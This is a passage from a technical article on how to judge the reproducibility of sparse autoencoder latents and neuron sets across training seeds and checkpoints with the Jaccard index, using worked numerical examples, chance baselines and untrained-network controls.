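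Suppose one run absorbs in this way and a second keeps the two features separate. The general latent fires on 20% of inputs in the first run and 25% in the second, so its J is 0.80. The specific latent fires on the same inputs in both runs, so its J is 1, although its decoder cosine is only 0.71. But on inputs that contain the specific feature, the first run has one active latent and the second has two, so J between the active-unit sets is 0.50. This disagreement is concentrated on a fifth of the general feature's inputs, and averaging over all inputs would mostly hide it.

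Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They did not test whether different seeds absorb the same words. If the general latents in two runs each lose 200 of the 1,000 tokens that start with S, with no lost tokens in common, they share 600 tokens and have a J of 0.60.

### Different bases for one subspace

North and east span the same plane as north-east and north-west, and each direction has a cosine of 0.71 with its nearest counterpart in the other pair, just above the usual cut-off of 0.7. The cosine can be lower in higher dimensions. In three dimensions, a direction can have a cosine of only 0.58 with each of three perpendicular axes, and in d dimensions it can have a cosine of only 1/√d with each of d perpendicular axes.

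Some concepts also vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that activations for concepts such as temperature, colour and the days of the week lie along curves and surfaces in Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE can represent such a shape with a few latents that span its whole subspace, or tile it with many latents that each cover a small part. The SAEs they studied mixed the two. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports that SAEs trained on points around a circle could slightly lower their loss by tiling the circle with more latents that each fired less often.

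Suppose two runs each tile a circle with twelve latents that cover 30 degrees each, but the second run's tiles are shifted by 15 degrees. Each latent shares half its arc with its nearest counterpart, so J is 1/3, although the decoder cosine is 0.97. With finer tiles, still shifted by half a tile, the cosine approaches 1 and J stays at 1/3. Comparing a latent with the union of the two tiles it overlaps in the second run raises J only to 1/2. J reaches 1 only when all the latents in each run are joined to cover the whole circle.

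Bhalla and colleagues argue that SAEs may vary between seeds because several tilings or bases can be equally valid. They show that this is a possible cause, but not how much of the observed variation it explains.

### Which latents recurred in 96 SAEs

Gerasimov and colleagues investigated that question by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. All of them received the same data in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The latent's estimated reappearance probability is

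p̂ = number of other SAEs with a match / 95.

The paper defines a latent as stable if p̂ is at least 0.95, meaning it has a match in at least 91 of the other SAEs, and unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05, meaning it has at most four matches. The average p̂ was about 0.75. One table lists 52.2% of latents as stable and 9.8% as unstable, while another, for the same layer and dictionary size, lists 44.7% and 8.0%. In both tables, more than a third of the latents are neither stable nor unstable.

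The shares also depend on the type of SAE. In this table, explained variance is the fraction of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE type | Average active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
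| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed the activations least well. The JumpReLU SAE matched the best TopK SAE's reconstruction with a third as many unstable latents, so better reconstruction does not always bring as much instability as it did with TopK. As training rose from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

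Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. Automatically generated descriptions used the word "substring" for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones. For example, one unstable latent responded to words beginning with "Div", and one stable latent responded to the phrase "no longer".

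These firing rates imply that, of the 64 latents active on each token, about 38 are stable, 3 are unstable and 23 come from the middle group. Unstable latents make up a tenth of the dictionary but only about a twentieth of a typical active-unit set. A low J on active-unit sets in these SAEs would have to come mainly from latents that recur in only some runs, or from differences in when matching latents fire.

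### How much unstable latents contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues then measured what was lost when they set latents to zero. They compared N randomly chosen stable latents with 4N unstable ones to make up for the unstable latents' lower activity. Based on average firing rates, the unstable group would have fired about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable group.

Removing the unstable latents reduced explained variance only slightly, while removing the smaller number of stable latents reduced it much more. Next-token prediction followed the same pattern when the SAE's reconstruction replaced GPT-2's activations. Two runs can therefore differ in many latents and still share most of what matters for reconstruction. J cannot show this because it gives every latent the same weight.

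A latent with a small average effect can still be meaningful. A latent for a rare spelling pattern may matter a great deal on the few tokens that contain the pattern, even though removing the latent would have little effect when averaged over all text.

### The subspace behind the unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the subspaces spanned by the unstable latents of different runs to see whether those latents had anything in common. They first calculated effective rank, a count of dimensions that gives less weight to those the latents hardly use. In samples of equal size, the effective rank was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable latents and about 80% for stable ones. The unstable latents therefore occupy a smaller region, but its effective rank is still about 450 to 500.

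They then took the r most important directions among run A's unstable latents and measured how much of run B's unstable latents lay within the subspace they span:

share explained = ‖P_A X_B‖² / ‖X_B‖².

X_B contains run B's unstable decoder directions, P_A projects them onto run A's subspace, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The subspace from one run accurately approximated the latents of another, and the paper concluded that the subspace recurs across runs even though the individual directions do not.

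A random 450-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space contains, on average, 59% of the squared length of an unrelated direction, so chance alone would produce a fairly high score. Better evidence of shared structure comes from a classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained to recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions. It worked almost as well on latents from another run as on latents from the run it was trained on, which means that unstable latents occupy similar and recognisable parts of activation space in both runs.

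One experiment used an artificial data set of 100 features in 32 dimensions to test whether a shared subspace could make latents unstable. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The subspaces spanned by these latents were still more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

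This shows that confining features to a small subspace is enough to make latents unstable, but differences in direction within the plane can't fully explain the instability. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of almost 46 degrees on either side, so four evenly spaced latents would match every direction in the plane, and twenty random ones would match about 99.7% of directions. A rate of 0.25 therefore suggests that many of the learned latents pointed partly out of the plane or that few represented it at all. In the real SAEs, latents can differ much more in direction within a subspace of hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.05 (for 450 dimensions).

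Gerasimov and colleagues state that the synthetic model and the subspace comparison support one mechanism for seed dependence but do not prove that it produces every unstable latent in a real model. Which latents count as stable or unstable also depends on the two cut-offs, although the main trends held when they varied these. Some unstable latents may belong to a shared subspace, while others may come from splitting, absorption or features that one run failed to learn.

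### Crowded latents recur more often

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that latents with many close neighbours were more likely to recur across runs. They had expected these latents to recur least, as they might if freedom to choose directions causes instability. The study used TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents, trained on Pythia-70M with three seeds for each setting. A latent counted as stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had one in neither. They excluded latents that matched in only one run and those that fired fewer than 100 times in the test text.

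Crowding here means a latent's average decoder cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. A randomly chosen stable latent was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time. Firing rate alone ranked such pairs correctly 61% of the time, and a classifier that combined crowding, firing rate and four other statistics from a single run reached 87%.

A crowded latent might match a nearby direction in another run by accident, so Lim and colleagues checked whether the matched latents fired together. With 64 active latents per token, the median correlation between the activations of a stable latent and its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement was highest among the most crowded latents. Crowding no longer predicted anything when they randomly rotated one dictionary, which preserves its internal crowding but destroys its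 relationship to the other.

Lim and colleagues' activation result is good evidence that their stable latents recur. Lim and colleagues also take it as evidence against the view that a match may be any direction in a shared subspace. But Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation concerns the unstable latents, which have no match whose activations could be compared. The two findings are compatible if unstable latents are spread thinly through a large subspace, where each has few close neighbours and many directions would serve equally well. The crowding result does count against the simpler idea that tight clusters of similar latents are the main source of instability.

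All runs in the study received the data in the same order, which probably made their latents easier to match, and most results come from only three seeds. When the SAE kept 256 latents per token instead of 64, the share of stable latents fell from 64% to 3%. Latents that never fired explain only part of this drop, since just 16% of those that did fire were stable.

### Comparing unions of latents

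The direct test for a split is to compare a latent in one run with a group of latents in the other. Chanin and colleagues do something similar within one SAE. They train a simple classifier to recognise a first letter from the single most useful latent, then from the best two, and so on. For the letter L, accuracy jumped when they added a second latent, because one latent responded to lower-case "l" and the other to upper-case "L".

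Leask and colleagues link latents from two SAEs whenever their decoder cosine exceeds a cut-off, then swap whole linked groups between the SAEs. But links can form chains. In the colour and shape example, if the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and equally long, "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square". A cut-off of 0.7 would therefore join all fifteen latents into one group, and swapping that group would show only that the two dictionaries as a whole represent the same nine objects.

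Decoder cosines can also miss a group entirely. Latents that tile a curve may point in quite different directions and rarely fire together, while latents that jointly span the curve's subspace tend to fire together. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for groups of latents whose firing patterns have unusually strong positive or negative relationships. In synthetic data, the groups they found matched the shapes they had built in.

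A researcher who searches for the best-matching group of latents can make unrelated runs appear to agree. Take again the two unrelated runs in which every latent fires on 10 random tokens out of 1,000. The best single match typically shares three tokens, for a J of 0.18. Adding three more latents that each cover two further tokens brings the total to nine of the ten. J rises only to 9/41, or 0.22, because the group also fires on 31 other tokens. A researcher who reports only the share of the original firing set that the group covers would report 90%.

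J on the union is therefore a safer measure than coverage. Researchers should also limit the size of the group, choose it on one set of inputs and score it on another, and run the same search on shuffled data. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) follows the first two rules for image models. It builds replacements for a latent from up to eight latents of another SAE and tests them on separate images.

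### Comparing subspaces

Comparing subspaces is an older idea. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* compares groups of neurons in image classifiers by the subspaces their activations span, on the reasoning that the next layer can undo many changes of basis. Li and colleagues had already reported that networks trained from different starting points shared small subspaces but not the particular units spanning them.

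The comparison is easier to pass when the subspaces have more dimensions. Two 450-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space must share at least 132 dimensions, since 450 + 450 − 768 = 132. Two sets of latents that both span the whole space agree perfectly, whatever they represent. A useful comparison therefore reports the share explained at each subspace dimension r alongside the share expected by chance, r/768. A stricter control would replace run A's unstable latents with an equal number of its other latents. If those explained run B's unstable latents just as well, the shared subspace would not be specific to the unstable group.

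A subspace score can also be too low. *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (Johnson, 2019) gives an example in which the match between two layers is 0 although their representations are isomorphic as vector spaces (an invertible linear map converts one into the other). This is weak similarity, because any two vector spaces of the same finite dimension are isomorphic. The example is a reason not to treat a match of 0 as proof that two layers are unrelated, but it doesn't show that they represent the same thing.

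### Moving energy between dictionaries

Optimal transport avoids having to choose groups in advance. Suvorikova and colleagues give each latent a weight equal to its share of the SAE's total activation energy. Moving energy from a latent in run A to one in run B carries a penalty of 2(1 − ρ) per unit, where ρ is their activation similarity, so the penalty ranges from 0 to 2. The researchers then look for the way to move all of run A's energy onto run B's latents that minimizes the total penalty, with each latent in run B receiving exactly its own share.

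They prove what happens in an idealised split. If a latent has energy m and one of its pieces has energy mᵢ, the piece receives a fraction mᵢ/m of the original latent's energy, and their similarity is

ρ = mᵢ / √(m × mᵢ) = √(mᵢ/m).

When the latent splits into four equal pieces, each receives 25%. Each piece's similarity to the original, ρ, is 0.5, so the cost is 1, half the maximum, even though the split has lost no information. With 100 equal pieces, ρ is 0.1 and the cost rises to 1.8, close to that of unrelated latents. The fractions describe both splits correctly, but a reader who saw only the total cost would conclude that the dictionaries differ greatly.

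The fractions are lenient in a different way, because the method assigns 100% of a latent's energy to other latents even when it has no counterpart. Suvorikova and colleagues can restrict the count to energy that moves at or below a chosen cost, but the result then depends on that limit. A limit of 1 accepts all of an equal four-way split but none of an equal five-way split, whose cost is 1.11. Their method also includes a penalty that spreads energy over more partners, and when the penalty is strong, even comparing an SAE with itself gives a substantial cost.

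In real SAEs, as in the masking experiment, disagreement between seeds was concentrated in latents that contribute relatively little to the reconstruction. Across six combinations of language model and dictionary size, the weakest latents together held about 10% of the energy but accounted for 28–40% of the transport cost between seeds. The strongest, with about half the energy, accounted for 16–29%.

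### When the individual latents matter

A shared subspace is little help to someone who needs a particular latent. If a reported latent for expressions of doubt does not reappear after retraining, the new SAE's latents may still span a 450-dimensional subspace that includes its direction, but no individual latent represents that direction. The finding has failed to replicate as reported, so a low J is the correct result.

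The same applies to anyone who uses a latent as a detector, because a "starts with S" latent that misses "short" is wrong on that token even if another latent carries the missing information. Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs of different sizes do not converge on one complete list of basic features, and they recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Presenting latents as the features of a model is a stronger claim, which comparisons of unions or subspaces cannot support.

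A researcher who needs a reproducible list of features can select the ones that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, merged near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, and its automatic descriptions were slightly more accurate on average (0.850 versus 0.818). But the extra training made some of the selected latents less reproducible, so the researcher would need to check recurrence again afterward.

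## When high overlap overstates reproducibility

Two runs can have a Jaccard overlap far above chance without sharing any input-specific activity. This happens when some units are active on almost every input, when the sets are so large that they have to overlap, or when labeling units only as active or inactive hides differences in sign and strength.

### Latents that are always on

Suppose two SAEs with 16,384 latents each activate 64 of them on every token. Twenty matched latents are always active in both runs. Each run draws its other 44 at random from the remaining 16,364, so those 44 carry no information about the text. The random draws add 44 × 44/16,364 = 0.12 shared latents on average, bringing the total to 20.12. The union has 128 − 20.12 = 107.88 latents, so the Jaccard overlap is 20.12/107.88, or about 0.19.

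This overlap is about 95 times the uniform chance value of 0.002, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. Both figures are correct, because the runs do share active features. But J would be the same if the runs processed unrelated texts, such as a recipe and a contract.

| Comparison | Shared latents | J |
|---|---|---|
| Same token, all latents | 20.12 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated tokens, all latents | 20.12 | 0.19 |
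| Same token, always-on latents removed | 0.12 | 0.0013 |
| Uniform chance for the full sets | 0.25 | 0.0020 |

The second row is the rate-matched null, which compares tokens from different documents. Its score equals the score on matching tokens, so none of the overlap depends on the input. Removing the always-on latents leads to the same conclusion, since the remaining overlap of 0.0013 is the chance value for two random sets of 44 latents from 16,364.

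Real latents do not split cleanly into always-on latents and the rest. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) calls a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. In the final layer of Gemma-2-2B, the paper reports 21 dense latents that promoted or suppressed next tokens starting with a particular letter. These were 20% of the layer's dense latents, which implies a total of about 105. If two runs learned the same 105, two unrelated tokens would share at least one of them on average, and more than four if the average firing rate were 20%. Dense latents can therefore raise the chance level well above the uniform value, though by less than the 20 always-on latents in the example.

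*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) examined SAEs trained in different ways on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found the same two densest latents in every one. One was active on about 40% of tokens and fired more often later in the text, while the other was active on about 35% and fired more often near the beginning.

A simple rate-matched null can fail to account for latents like these. Suppose position alone determines when both latents fire, and both runs learn them perfectly. On the same token, the runs share 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75 of these latents on average. On tokens from random positions in different documents, they share 0.40² + 0.35² = 0.28. The difference looks like agreement about the input but reflects only position. Drawing the mismatched token from the same position in another document removes this difference. A stricter comparison uses another occurrence of the same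 word, which tests whether the runs respond similarly to the context as well as to the word.

Dense latents reflect something in the language model, so they shouldn't be discarded as noise, and their recurrence is a real form of reproducibility. Sun and colleagues removed the dense latents' subspace from Gemma's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents than the original, whereas removing the subspace of an equal number of other latents had no such effect. Researchers can report J separately for dense and sparse latents, so that readers don't mistake a finding about the model in general for one about a particular sentence.

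A dense latent may also lack a fixed meaning. Two latents with opposite directions seemed to correspond to "casino facts" and "looking for a buyer" in one passage, but to "healthcare" and "press conference" in another. Sun and colleagues steered Gemma's writing towards one latent or the other and asked a language model which latent's examples the result resembled. The answer was "unclear" 4% of the time when the examples came from the same passage, but 71% when they came from other passages. Two runs could reproduce such a latent's firing set almost exactly even though a label such as "healthcare" would fail on a different document.

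### Sets that have to overlap

Two sets of a and b units from a pool of N must share at least a + b − N units. If each set contains 75% of the pool, they share at least half of it, so J cannot be below 0.50, and random sets average 0.60. With 90% in each set, the minimum is 0.80 and the random average is 0.82. If every non-zero activation is counted in a network with smooth activation functions, nearly every neuron is in both sets, and J is close to 1 for any two inputs.

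When most units are active, comparing the inactive ones can be more informative. Suppose each run activates 900 of 1,000 units and the runs share 820. The union has 980 members and J is 0.84, barely above the chance value of 0.82. Each run also leaves 100 units inactive, 20 of them in both runs. J for the inactive sets is 20/180, or 0.11, about twice its chance value of 0.053. J ignores units outside both sets, so the same data give different scores depending on whether the researcher compares active or inactive units.

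Firing sets have the same problem. Two latents that each fire on 20% of tokens, independently of each other, have a J of 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* counted a feature as novel only below a cut-off of 0.1. A dense latent could hardly ever count as novel, whatever it responded to, because its overlap with almost any other dense latent would exceed that cut-off.

### Lost signs and strengths

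Suppose a researcher ranks neurons by the absolute size of their effect on the correct answer and keeps the top 100 in each run. If both runs select the same 100, J is 1, even if 50 of them support the answer in one run and oppose it in the other. Some brain-imaging researchers count a unit as shared only if its sign matches across runs, and under that rule J falls to 0.50. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* avoids the problem by keeping only neurons with positive scores, whose activations support the correct answer.

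SAE activations are never negative, so an SAE often represents a signed quantity with two latents that point in opposite directions. For each pair of latents, Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder vectors by that of the decoder vectors. A latent's score was its highest product with any other latent. Two nearly opposite latents score close to 1, because both cosines are close to −1. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

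Matching by the absolute value of the cosine can confuse a latent with its opposite. If one latent fires on 45% of tokens, its opposite fires on 40%, and they never fire together, treating them as one unit makes that unit active on 85% of tokens. Two unrelated units with that firing rate would have a J of 0.74. A token would also count as shared when the runs activated opposite latents on it.

Researchers disagree about why these pairs exist. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* suggests that they result from a failure of optimisation, with the less active latent cancelling unwanted activity in the other. Sun and colleagues argue that each pair reconstructs one line in activation space. Their removal experiment is evidence that dense latents as a group have a real source, but it does not show that both members of every pair are useful. Under either explanation, a matching rule should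 keep the sign.

Thresholding also discards activation strength. If three matched latents have activations of 10, 1 and 1 in run A, and 1, 10 and 1 in run B, J on non-zero activations is 1 because the same latents are active in both runs, even though a different one is strongest in each. The correlation is −0.5, and the weighted Jaccard index is (1 + 1 + 1)/(10 + 10 + 1), or about 0.14.

### Reliable groups, less reliable individuals

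Averaging can also produce a high J that does not apply to individual cases. Klingelhöfer-Jens, Ehlers and colleagues (2022), in *Robust group- but limited individual-level (longitudinal) reliability*, studied how people learn and unlearn fear. During acquisition, the learning phase, participants saw two grey patterns, one of which was always followed by an electric shock. The next day, during extinction, they saw both patterns without shocks. They repeated the experiment six months later. Of 120 participants, 71 remained in the analyses comparing the two visits.

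The brain maps showed where people responded more strongly to the pattern paired with the shock than to the other pattern. The individual maps used a lenient threshold of p < 0.01, without correction for the number of voxels tested. The intraclass correlations compare people across the two visits at each voxel and are then averaged over the brain.

| Measure across six months | Acquisition | Extinction |
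|---|---|---|
| Average J for individual maps | 0.076 | 0.007 |
| J for group maps | 0.620 | 0.057 |
| Average intraclass correlation | 0.17 | 0.01 |

For acquisition, J was about eight times as high for the group as for individuals, whose scores ranged from 0 to 0.40. On average, less than a tenth of the voxels active in either of a person's two sessions, six months apart, were active in both. A reader who saw only the group score might expect a person's map to recur much more fully than it did. For extinction, even the group maps hardly overlapped.

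A simple model shows how averaging can have this effect. Suppose a fraction s of the variance in each person's map comes from a pattern common to everyone, and the rest is unrelated between people and visits. The correlation between two group averages of n people is then

ns / (1 + (n − 1)s).

With s = 0.05 and n = 71, this is 0.79, although two maps from the same person have a correlation of only 0.05. Averaging cancels most of what differs between maps and keeps the small part they share.

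In the real data, a person's map during acquisition resembled their own later map more than it resembled other people's, so some individual pattern persisted. This was not true for extinction. Klingelhöfer-Jens and colleagues also caution that people may have changed over the six months, so low individual scores do not prove that the scans were too noisy.

Set size may explain part of the difference between the group and individual scores, since averaging makes weaker responses significant and larger maps overlap more by chance. This matters most for small regions. In the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, the group J was 0.898, but the average individual J was 0.132. If 95% of the region's voxels were active on each visit, maps with randomly placed active voxels would have a J of 0.90. Without knowing how many voxels were active, we can't tell from the group score whether the same parts of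 the region responded on each visit.

Interpretability researchers face the same choice when they average activations over many inputs. In the example with 20 always-on latents, selecting the 20 most frequently active latents in each run would give identical sets and a J of 1. This J compares the runs' average behaviour and doesn't measure how similarly they respond to any particular sentence.

### Untrained networks as a control

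Two runs on the same text can also agree because both receive the same common words. An SAE can devote latents to these words without finding anything the language model has learned. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that 76% of the SAE features it tested were activated by a single token on its own. It argues that the most common tokens each take up a whole feature, while rarer tokens with similar meanings share one.

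To test how much of a score depends on learning, a researcher can repeat the comparison on a network with the same architecture but random weights, keeping the SAE method, text, matching rule and threshold the same. If J is just as high, the overlap does not require anything the network learned. If J is much lower, the architecture, text and SAE method are not enough to produce the original score.

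Gerasimov and colleagues ran this control on GPT-2. They call it a "dead-salmon" baseline, after an fMRI analysis that found apparent brain activity in a dead fish because it lacked proper correction. They trained SAEs with different seeds on a trained GPT-2 and on a randomly initialised one, then varied the decoder cosine required for a match. Across a wide range of cut-offs, a large share of latents remained stable in the trained network. In the random network, the stable share dropped sharply, leaving most latents unstable.

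Varying the cut-off makes this result more convincing, because a single cut-off that is very low or very high could hide a real difference between the networks. If the cut-off were low enough, every latent in either network would have a match, and if it were high enough, almost none would.

The SAEs on the random network could still receive high automatic explanation scores, so a high score did not show that the underlying network had been trained. For these scores, one language model describes what a latent responds to, and a model then uses the description to predict where the latent fires. Within the trained GPT-2, perfect explanation scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones.

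Heap, Lawson and colleagues had already found this in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They compared each trained model with several random versions. One was the model before training. Another had new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, and a third also had new random weights but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens. As a further control, they ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of the embedding each time a token appeared.

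The explanation scores covered 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. The scores therefore depended on each token having a consistent vector, but hardly at all on what the later layers had learned. For example, one latent from an untrained network fired on the word "papers", a pattern that is easy to describe correctly.

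The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models. Heap and colleagues note that earlier studies of one-layer language models and of models trained on chess also found clear differences, so explanation scores sometimes do differ between trained and random networks. Latents in the random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks fired on a wider variety of tokens in later layers. Some of these broader latents still had good explanations.

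Random networks produced explainable latents in both studies but few stable ones in GPT-2, perhaps partly because of dictionary size. GPT-2 has about 50,000 distinct tokens, but the SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' main set-up had only 16,384 latents, so SAEs trained with different seeds may have assigned latents to different tokens or grouped the rarer tokens differently. The SAEs that Heap and colleagues trained on the largest Pythia model had about 262,000 latents, more than enough for one per token. Latents in a random network might recur more often with dictionaries of that size, but neither study tested this.

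Gerasimov and colleagues compared decoder directions, so their result does not give J for firing sets in random networks. Two untrained language models with different random weights could each have a latent that fires only on the word "papers", and on every occurrence of it. The two firing sets would have a J of 1 even though neither model had learned anything. A study that matches latents by their activity therefore needs an untrained control that uses the same matching rule.

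### Artefacts that survive the control

If J is high in trained networks and low in random ones, the overlap depends on training. The latents may still not correspond to parts of the model's computation, because the SAE method may make the same error in every run. That error may occur only when the network has learned something that the method distorts.

Suppose, as an example of absorption, that 1,000 tokens start with S, and the "starts with S" latent in each of two runs misses the same 200 because more specific latents absorb them. J between the two firing sets is 1, but J between either set and all 1,000 tokens is 0.80. An untrained network may have no general representation of first letters to absorb, so the untrained-network control would not expose the error. Comparing the latent with an independent list of words that start with S would expose it.

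Trained networks can also learn accidental features of their data, such as a standard notice that appears on thousands of web pages. Every SAE trained on that network may find a latent for the notice, while SAEs trained on a random network may not. The latent is reproducible and reflects the model, but a researcher who interprets it as a general concept would be wrong. Testing the latent on text from another source is a better check of that interpretation than training SAEs with more seeds.

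The choice of random network also affects the comparison. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, random networks that preserved the scale of the trained weights were closer to the trained model on standard SAE measures than the network at initialization was. They suspect that weight scale explains this. A researcher who compared the trained model only with the network at initialization could mistake a difference in scale for an effect of learning.

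A weak but trained model can help test explanations that a random one cannot. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* used GPT-2 to test whether tasks might share neurons only because they share vocabulary. GPT-2 can represent the meanings of words, but it scored no better than chance on the study's reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but, unlike those of the six stronger models, did not separate formal, physical and social reasoning from one another. This suggests that shared vocabulary alone does not produce the finer divisions. But the stronger models had at least 24 billion parameters, far more than GPT-2, so the comparison does not separate the effect of reasoning ability from that of size.

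## Comparing checkpoints and runs with different histories

The expected overlap depends on how much history the two networks share. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run share their starting weights and nearly all of their training, so a Jaccard index of 0.3 between their sets of active neurons would indicate a large change. The same index would be surprisingly high for two models trained from different seeds.

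### Four comparisons

| Comparison | Shared from the start | What J can show | Suitable baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two checkpoints of one run | Initial weights, neuron numbers, all training up to the earlier checkpoint | How much of the active set has lasted | Repeated selection on one checkpoint; other separations; independent seeds |
| Two model seeds | Architecture and usually the data, but not neuron numbers | Whether matched neurons respond to the same inputs | Mismatched texts; untrained models |
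| Two SAE seeds on one model | The model and its activations | Whether the latents depend on the SAE's random start | Mismatched tokens; SAE pairs with other amounts of training |
| One SAE on several checkpoints | The latents and their numbers, and the model's earlier training | Whether the checkpoints activate the same latents | The SAE's reconstruction error at each checkpoint; an SAE trained on the other checkpoint |

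Independent models can have very few neurons in common. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, correlated the activations of every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 seeds over 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning they had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs. If 5% of the neurons in each active set have a counterpart, and counterparts always fire together, J is 0.05/(2 − 0.05), or about 0.026. A score of 0.02 would then be close to the maximum, provided the researcher counts the unmatched neurons.

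Fine-tuned copies of one model fall between the first two rows of the table, because they inherit the original's neuron numbering and most of its weights. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trained copies of eight language models on four tasks with three seeds each, for a total of 96 runs. The statistical tests count only the 32 combinations of task and model as independent, since the three seeds in each share a model and data. Overlaps between such copies should not be treated as independent either.

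### Why neighbouring checkpoints look alike

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps and never reorders its neurons. Neuron 500 at step 10,000 is neuron 500 at step 9,000 with slightly different weights, so its number identifies it throughout the run. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, put a limit on how much one step can change. In plain gradient descent, each step changes the weights by the learning rate η times the gradient. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, and a change in the weights alters a layer's activations by at most L times as much, then one step moves the activations by at most

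η × L × G.

After n steps, the limit is n times larger. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real training may not meet these conditions, but the argument explains why J is close to 1 for checkpoints a few steps apart, regardless of what the network is learning.

A model component can keep the same index across checkpoints while its function changes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. In the small model Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance remained stable.

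If 2% of the neurons in an active set give way to others every 1,000 steps and none return, the fraction r that remains gives J = r/(2 − r):

| Steps between checkpoints | Neurons remaining | J |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 82% | 0.69 |
| 50,000 | 36% | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.07 |

The rate of change is the same in every row, but a researcher could report near-perfect stability if they saved checkpoints often and almost complete turnover if they saved them rarely.

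Tigges and colleagues calculated J between the circuit at each checkpoint and those at earlier ones, giving recent checkpoints more weight. A circuit is a set of components, here attention heads and whole feedforward layers, that is enough to perform a task. Because of the weighting, the score partly measures closeness in time. They also found that circuits grew more similar to the final one during training, but any network that changes gradually would show this trend.

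Larger models had higher scores and fewer sudden drops, which Tigges and colleagues interpret as greater stability. But larger models also had larger circuits, and replacing one component lowers J less in a larger circuit. Replacing one of k components gives J = (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is 0.67 for a circuit of 5 components and 0.96 for one of 50. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from circuit size.

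Researchers should measure J at several separations and from several starting points. If J levels off above chance as the separation grows, part of the set persists, but if it keeps falling towards chance, the whole set is being replaced. The starting point matters because networks often change faster early in training. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through three checkpoints and found that more of them remained universal from 200k to 300k than from 100k to 200k. Fewer remained universal in the middle layers than in the early or late ones.

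Independent seeds with the same amount of training provide a second reference. Their neurons have to be matched by activity, so the researcher should match neurons between checkpoints the same way, ignoring the neuron numbers. Otherwise the matching method would give the checkpoints an advantage. If J is 0.60 between two distant checkpoints and 0.55 between independent seeds, training on the same data would produce most of the overlap even without a shared history.

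### Repeating the selection on one checkpoint

Some methods of selecting neurons or heads are partly random and return a different set each time. If two selections from the same checkpoint have a J of only 0.80, then a J of 0.75 between two checkpoints is nearly as high as the method allows.

Tied scores can inflate overlap. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained language models to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two models' groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes barely more than a random baseline. Their ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped much more, but this overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu chose at random among heads with equal scores.

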